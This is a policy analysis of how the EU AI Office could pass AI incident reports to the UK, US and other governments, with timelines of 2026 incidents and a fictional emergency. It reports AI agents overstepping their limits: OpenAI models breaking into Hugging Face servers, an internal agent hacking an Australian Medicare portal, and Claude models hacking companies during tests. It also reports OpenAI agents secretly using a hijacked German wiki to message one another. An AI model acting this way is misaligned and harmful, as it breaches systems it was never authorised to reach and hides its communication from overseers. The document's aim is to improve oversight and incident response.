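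Secrecy rules are more limited. Under the executive order on classification, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that was produced for it. A company's own test results normally fall outside these categories, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons design. The government therefore usually cannot classify an existing Model Report just because it dislikes where the report might go.

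The 2007 EU–US security agreement requires American consent before the Commission passes on classified information it received from the US government. If an American agency sends a classified assessment of a model that the AI Office is already investigating, the Office should store the assessment separately from its own evidence. Otherwise it may be unable to show that a warning to Japan was based on the provider's report and not on the American assessment.

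### Reservations in the EU

The June order hardened European opinion. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, says the order confirmed European worries about depending on American AI. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions. In the same month, France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it was replacing Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with a French supplier.

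CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company to see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure. People who share that anger may ask why the EU should send its findings to Washington without getting anything in return. The best answer is that the US government may be the only one able to stop an American model, so withholding a warning in protest would increase the danger to Europeans as well as Americans.

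The fear that American agencies would misuse the information is better founded. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The agency would therefore have a use for any unfixed flaw described in a European file. The Court of Justice also struck down EU–US data arrangements in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

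Companies will lobby over the terms. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI were among more than 40 European companies that asked the Commission in July 2025 to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years. Companies have a fair point about confidentiality, because a foreign government might pass their secrets to a competitor. The Commission could address this concern with tight limits on use and a right to be notified. It should not give providers a general veto, because the provider with the most to hide would be the most likely to use it.

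The final European objection is that the AI Office should do its own job first. In the open letter that Uuk summarised in November, safety groups and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. If the AI Office shares these declarations, a foreign government may assume that the office has checked them when it has only received them.

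Developers' reluctance to give the AI Office access makes checking harder. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes this reluctance to the Office being a regulator. But it also finds the EU's approach more accountable than the US's in one respect, because the EU's powers are set out in a published law, while the US uses a classified threshold to decide which models to preview.

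### The UK between Washington and Brussels

The British government wants to keep its early access to American models, so it has usually avoided confronting the White House. In February 2025 the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. That September the two countries signed a technology deal in which they promised closer work between their AI institutes, but within three months the US had suspended it over wider trade disagreements.

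Britain's case for this approach is easy to understand, because AISI depends on goodwill. This reliance worked well for a long time, and AISI could test the Mythos preview while the Commission was still asking for a meeting. Its weakness became obvious in September 2026, when one request from Washington threatened AISI's access to every new American model.

European files would give the UK a second source of information that the White House does not control, and the UK may hesitate to use it for that reason. If American officials concluded that AISI was getting secrets through Brussels that the US had asked companies to withhold, they might stop tolerating AISI's direct access, which is more useful to it than reports. The UK would probably accept a warning about an imminent danger without much thought, but it might be more cautious about a regular supply of Model Reports on American companies.

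The October reversal reduces this tension but doesn't remove it. British ministers could now argue that the US has accepted early sharing with AISI in principle, so a European report on the same model reveals nothing that Washington wants hidden. That argument works for information about a model's capabilities but is weaker for development plans or defences against theft.

The UK is also moving closer to the EU's position. According to Butcher, it was preparing in October to push for tougher AI security and international regulation. However, it has yet to give AISI the legal powers that would make it less dependent on either side.

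### The midterms and the EU's new push

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU hopes a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies will make a global AI agreement easier. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI governance but would take time. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

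The election will probably change the political mood more than the rules. Democrats will chair the House Judiciary Committee from January 2027, so subpoenas over European regulation should become less likely. Other committees could make the administration explain publicly why it blocked allies from testing models.

However, the president still controls nearly everything that could obstruct a transfer. The Commerce Department issues export orders, the White House calls the companies, and CAISI reports to the administration. Congress would need his signature, or two-thirds of both chambers, to change the law. Democrats may not want to change it in the EU's favour either, since members of both parties have complained that European digital rules single out American companies. The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passed it, would strengthen the legal basis for another order like the one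 in June.

A global agreement might eventually settle which incidents governments must report to one another, but it will not come soon enough for an emergency in early 2027. The AI Office should use the midterms as an opportunity to negotiate a narrow arrangement on emergencies, which would require Trump to concede much less than he would by accepting international rules for AI.

### Lowering the obstacles

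The AI Office can reduce American suspicion by telling the US government whenever it warns a third country about an American model. It should normally notify both governments at the same time, because telling the US earlier would give the White House time to pressure the provider, and telling it later would look like concealment. If the US is the only country that can stop the model, the Office should tell the US government first.

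The AI Office can get consent from providers most easily before they have a reason to refuse. When a company submits its first Model Report, the Office could ask it to agree in advance that particular types of document, such as initial incident reports, can be shared with named foreign bodies for defensive use. The company could still withdraw consent under pressure, but it would have to do so in writing and explain why.

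The Office should ask providers to mark any passage they believe needs an American export licence, and to disclose any conditions attached to the licence. Providers could then apply for licences that already list the UK, Japan and other likely recipients. They are also better placed than the Commission to ask the Commerce Department whether test results and incident reports are controlled at all, because a formal question from Brussels might lead the department to claim more authority than it has claimed so far.

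The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, linked to existing plans for the EU and the US to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules. It would give officials a place to settle disputes like the one over Mythos before they affect the response to an emergency. The group should include officials from the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director who can lift restrictions, as well as testers from CAISI.

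In Brussels, the Commission could win more trust by applying the same sharing rules to Mistral AI as to OpenAI, and by telling the European Parliament each year how many transfers it made and to whom. Building the AI Office's own capacity to test cyber capabilities, as CEPS recommends, would also help, because a finding from the Office's own tests is easier to defend than a company's claim. The Office would still need access to the model to run those tests.

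The British government should ask the White House to put the October reversal in writing and to confirm that AISI may receive safety information from the EU as well as from companies. Until it has that assurance, the least provocative option is for the provider to send its report directly to AISI and for the AI Office to confirm only that AISI's copy matches its own.

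## Timing a transfer in the incidents of 2026 and in a worked emergency

Even a lawful transfer with political backing is useless if it arrives after the damage is done. The public record gives at least some dates for three incidents that OpenAI's models caused in 2026. In all three, most of the delay came before any regulator had information to share.

| | Hugging Face breach | German wiki | Australian Medicare portal |
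|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | About two months in the spring | 19 June |
| OpenAI found out | 19–20 July | Weeks before 5 September; exact date not public | By 12 August |
| The EU learned | Probably 20 or 21 July | Report confirmed in September; date not public | No notice is public |
| Other governments learned | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face | Date not public | 10 September |
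| The public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | By 5 September | By 24 September |

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

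OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's first security alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, two days after the first alert.

The Commission heard slightly earlier. According to a news item carried by Euronext, EU officials told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public. Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI could hardly have reported its part in the breach before learning of it, so the Commission almost certainly received its notice on 20 or 21 July. That was well within the Code's five-day limit and nearly two weeks before the AI Office could fine anyone for reporting late.

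This is the best performance of the three cases, but the AI Office had almost nothing to share because its information was at most about a day ahead of news reports.

There is no public date for any notice from OpenAI to the British or American government. AISI had commented on the breach by 23 July, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, but by then AISI could have read about the breach on OpenAI's website. Some American authorities wanted more information than OpenAI had published. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the last week of August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

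The early accounts of the breach were also unreliable. The Record noted that Hugging Face and OpenAI described different routes of entry. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that a "pre-release model" had taken part. A week later it added that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. That correction matters in EU law because the AI Act may not cover such prototypes. The full technical report followed on 26 August, more than six weeks after the intrusion. An official who forwards a provider's first report should therefore mark the facts that nobody outside the company has checked.

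### The German wiki

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to message one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, though its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

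Later in September, Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires, or only after the researchers had made the incident public.

It is also unclear which deadline applied. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so the case doesn't fit the Code's categories well. TNW pointed out that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but without concrete consequences.

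OpenAI said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world on the issue, according to a Reuters report summarised by PYMNTS. If so, several governments may have had OpenAI's account without help from Brussels. But the company did not say which agencies or when it had contacted them, so it may not have warned them before the news broke.

The AI Office can also know about an incident without having received a formal report. In September a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had not filed a report on a further incident, known as "RubyGems", but that the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A foreign government should therefore ask what the AI Office knows about an incident rather than whether it has received a report.

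### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia's case is the best documented, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them.

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, set to research medical spending, hacks a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieves public and non-public data. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated this to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, presumably because of the time difference.)
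- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of past training and test runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the flaw is real.
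- **19 September:** The news has reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hollingworth (2026) reported this on 24 September in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

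OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the victim. The government then took nine days to pass the information on internally. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so these delays did little damage this time.

A report to the AI Office could have shortened the second delay. If OpenAI had treated its note of 12 August as the start of a five-day deadline, the AI Office would have had a report by 17 August. If the office had phoned Canberra the next day, the call would have come more than three weeks before OpenAI's email. It is doubtful that the AI Act required such a report, since the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, but the example shows how early reporting to the AI Office could get a warning to a country outside the EU sooner.

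### Whether the AI Office passed anything on

There is no public sign that the AI Office gave another government information about any of the three incidents.

This absence proves little about the Hugging Face breach and the wiki, because a confidential transfer would normally stay confidential and a phone call leaves few traces. The Australian documents are better evidence. They show that the AI Safety Institute, the AI Office's natural contact in Canberra, had to wait for news of the breach to be passed up from a public inbox at Services Australia. The AI Office therefore either did not know about the breach before then or did not tell the institute.

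### The AI Office's questions to providers

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler had found the supervision before August very cooperative.

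On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One security question is whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes both speeches.

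She named no companies. But on the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Constantin adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent requests. It is unclear how far these requests overlap with the letters of 24 August.

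In an emergency, the EU can share a first notice quickly, but a file detailed enough to be worth studying takes months. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach within about a day of understanding it, yet twelve weeks later the AI Office was still asking for better documents.

The companies' lawyers may slow the transfer further. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts these incidents outside the AI Office's authority. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that the Act may not cover similar incidents in the future.

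The involvement of a released model supports that view. By OpenAI's account, the prototype did most of the damage, but agents running the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied private data from Hugging Face. The duty to report could therefore rest on a model already on the market. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

The dispute matters less for requests than for incident reports. The AI Office can ask a company how it contains its models because the answer also bears on the models it sells. But a company that contests the question can gain time, because under the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, a provider may ask for a longer deadline if it gives reasons before the first one expires. The Commission must then consider whether the extension would harm its investigation. In an emergency,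 the Commission should set a deadline in hours and refuse to extend it.

Under the same regulation, the Commission can check a company's account by having experts evaluate the model. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, without a public call for applicants, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would let the company follow the testers' work. Appointing other experts takes longer unless the Commission already has a standing list of them, so it should draw up that list now.

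### A fictional emergency, day by day

This example again uses Orrin Labs, the fictional American provider of the model Orrin 5. On Wednesday 3 February 2027 (day 0), its security team establishes that criminals have used Orrin 5 to break into cloud companies in Ireland, Britain and the United States and copy their customers' data. The attacks have not disrupted infrastructure, so the Code's deadline for an initial report is five days rather than two. Orrin Labs submits the report to the AI Office on Monday 8 February (day 5).

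The table estimates when the UK and US governments would find out. The law sets a minimum time only for the contested route. The other figures assume that the AI Office works quickly and needs about a day to write and approve a summary.

| Route | London knows | Washington knows | What takes longest | What would remove the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct notice from the provider | Day 1, if the provider is willing | Day 1, if the provider is willing | The company's decision to tell anyone | Named contacts and a time limit in the company's incident plan |
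| Provider consent | Days 7 to 10 | Days 6 to 8 | The wait for the report, then for the company's lawyers | An early call, and consent given in advance |
| Arrangement already in force | Day 6 | Day 6 | The wait for the report | An early call to the AI Office |
| No arrangement, warning only | Day 5 or 6 | Day 5 or 6 | The wait for the report | An early call, and a template for the warning |
| No arrangement, confidential file | May at best | May at best | Negotiating the arrangement | A text that both sides have already agreed |
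| Contested disclosure | Day 19 at the earliest | Day 19 at the earliest | Two waiting periods of a week each | A non-confidential version sent with the report |

**Direct notice.** If Orrin Labs calls both capitals on the morning of 4 February, no other route can be as fast. That speed depends on the developer acting promptly, which varied in the real cases. OpenAI went public one day after linking its models to the Hugging Face breach, but took 29 days to email Services Australia about the Medicare portal.

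The US will probably get the call, given the White House's demand of October 2026. The UK has no such leverage and may hear later or receive only the public version.

The AI Office can easily improve this route. The Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025, and it could add one line asking which other governments the company has informed, when and through whom. An official would then see at once on day 5 whether the company had informed the UK government. The question might also remind a company to contact a government it had forgotten.

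**Provider consent.** The AI Office asks Orrin Labs on day 5 for permission to send the report to both governments. No rule sets a deadline for the company's reply. Its lawyers will worry about lawsuits from the cloud companies, and they may want to know the White House's view before agreeing to share the report with the UK. Getting consent in two or three days would be a good result, and the company may well refuse.

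The AI Office should ask for an answer within 24 hours and send its warning without waiting for the reply. If Orrin Labs had agreed in advance to let the Office share initial incident reports, the Office could send the file on day 5. Advance consent therefore saves one to five days, mostly for London.

If an arrangement is already in force, the AI Office needs nobody's permission to share, provided that the recipient counts as a regulatory authority. It writes a summary, a senior official approves it, and both governments have it on day 6. The AI Office knows nothing for five of those six days, so even a perfect arrangement would save at most one day unless something also shortens the wait for the report.

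Signatories can report before the five-day limit. The AI Office could ask them to phone a duty officer as soon as they reasonably suspect that their model was involved in an attack, and to send the written report later. If Orrin Labs phoned on day 1, a summary of the call could reach London on day 2. The company would be reporting guesses, and some calls would turn out to be false alarms, but a false alarm does very little harm as long as the call is short and the AI Office labels the information as unconfirmed.

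The Irish cloud company's own report would also help. Under the EU's cybersecurity rules, the company must give an early warning within 24 hours, and Ireland's incident response team could pass the technical details to its British counterpart. The warning might attribute the attack to an AI agent without identifying whose it was, as Hugging Face's announcement did in July. The UK government might therefore know by day 2 how to block the attack but still need the AI Office or Orrin Labs to identify the model.

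Staffing could easily undo these gains. When the new enforcement powers began in August, the unit that uses them had 36 people, according to TNW. Few of them can approve a transfer of confidential information, and one of those few may be on holiday. If Orrin Labs had filed its report on a Friday evening, an office without weekend cover would not have started reading it until Monday.

With **no arrangement**, which is roughly the present situation for both the UK and the US, the AI Office can still send a warning without secrets on day 5 or 6. The Office could say that criminals are using Orrin 5 against cloud companies, describe the signs of an attack and advise which connections to block. A network engineer in Manchester would probably find this more useful than the confidential report.

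London would still lack the chain of events, the company's own response and its reasons for thinking that the danger has passed. If the Commission began negotiating an arrangement on day 5, finishing within three months would be fast. That means May 2027, by which time the criminals will have moved on and Orrin Labs may have replaced the model. If both sides had already agreed on a text, they might sign it within a week or two, although it could take longer if the arrangement needed the Council's approval.

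**Contested disclosure.** Suppose the AI Office wants to send a passage that Orrin Labs calls confidential, and uses the objection procedure in Article 9(6) of the implementing regulation, which may not apply to foreign transfers at all. The shortest possible calendar is this:

1. On Monday 8 February, day 5, the Commission tells Orrin Labs what it intends to disclose.
2. On Monday 15 February, day 12, Orrin Labs objects at the end of its week.
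3. On the same day the Commission adopts a reasoned decision and notifies the company.
4. On Monday 22 February, day 19, the second week ends and the Commission may disclose the passage.

If Orrin Labs did not object, the Commission could disclose on day 12. If it did object, the earliest date would be day 19, and that assumes the Commission drafts, checks and signs a reasoned decision within hours of receiving the objection, which would be remarkably fast. Weekends can also add time, because periods under the regulation start on the next working day. If day 5 fell on a Friday, the first week would not start until Monday, and the earliest date would be about day 22.

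Orrin Labs could then go to court. In a cartel case over car glass, Pilkington obtained an order in March 2013 that stopped the Commission from publishing details the company considered confidential, and the General Court did not decide the case until July 2015. A judge would presumably be quicker, and less patient with the company, if an attack were still under way. Even so, an emergency plan should not rely on this route.

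Most such disputes would not arise if every incident report came with a non-confidential version. Preparing one on day 5 would take Orrin Labs' lawyers an afternoon, and the AI Office could send it to the UK government the same day.

The first transfer will contain only what is in the initial report, whichever route it takes. Under the Code, Orrin Labs need not send its next update until 8 March, day 33. An official who waits for the contested route will therefore send London only that preliminary account, two weeks after the British could have received a warning based on it.

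### Comparison with New York and California

New York's law would give Orrin Labs 72 hours to report, so the state could know by Saturday 6 February (day 3), two days before the AI Office could and three days before a summary from Brussels could reach London. California's 15-day reporting deadline would fall on 18 February. A warning from Brussels, a file sent with the company's consent and a summary under an existing arrangement would all reach London before then, but a contested disclosure or a confidential file that has to wait for a new arrangement would not arrive in that time.

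These comparisons make the state laws look better than they are. An attack in which criminals only copy data would probably not meet their narrow definition of an incident, so the reporting period under either law might never start. Even if it did, nothing guarantees that New York would pass the report to the US federal government, let alone to the UK.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline still gives the EU a useful argument. Companies that have to meet it will need staff who can write a report over a weekend, so they can hardly claim that calling the AI Office by day 3 is impossible.

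### Delays on the receiving side

The day counts above stop when a message arrives, and Australia's experience suggests that this is too early. If the UK government handled a European summary as the Australian government handled OpenAI's email, a message that left Brussels on day 6 would reach the prime minister's office on day 15. That nine-day delay would be longer than the time Orrin Labs and the AI Office had taken before the message was sent.

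Most of the delay would be avoidable. OpenAI wrote to an address for members of the public, which may have been the only one it had, and the message waited until the daily check. Services Australia then spent a weekend and two working days confirming the flaw before the news spread further. Checking the report was sensible, but the cyber security coordinator could have heard about it on 11 September, while it was still unconfirmed, and waited for the result.

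The AI Office should therefore test the duty numbers on its contact list a few times a year, at night and without notice. It should also agree with each likely recipient on who else in that government hears about an unconfirmed warning on the first day.
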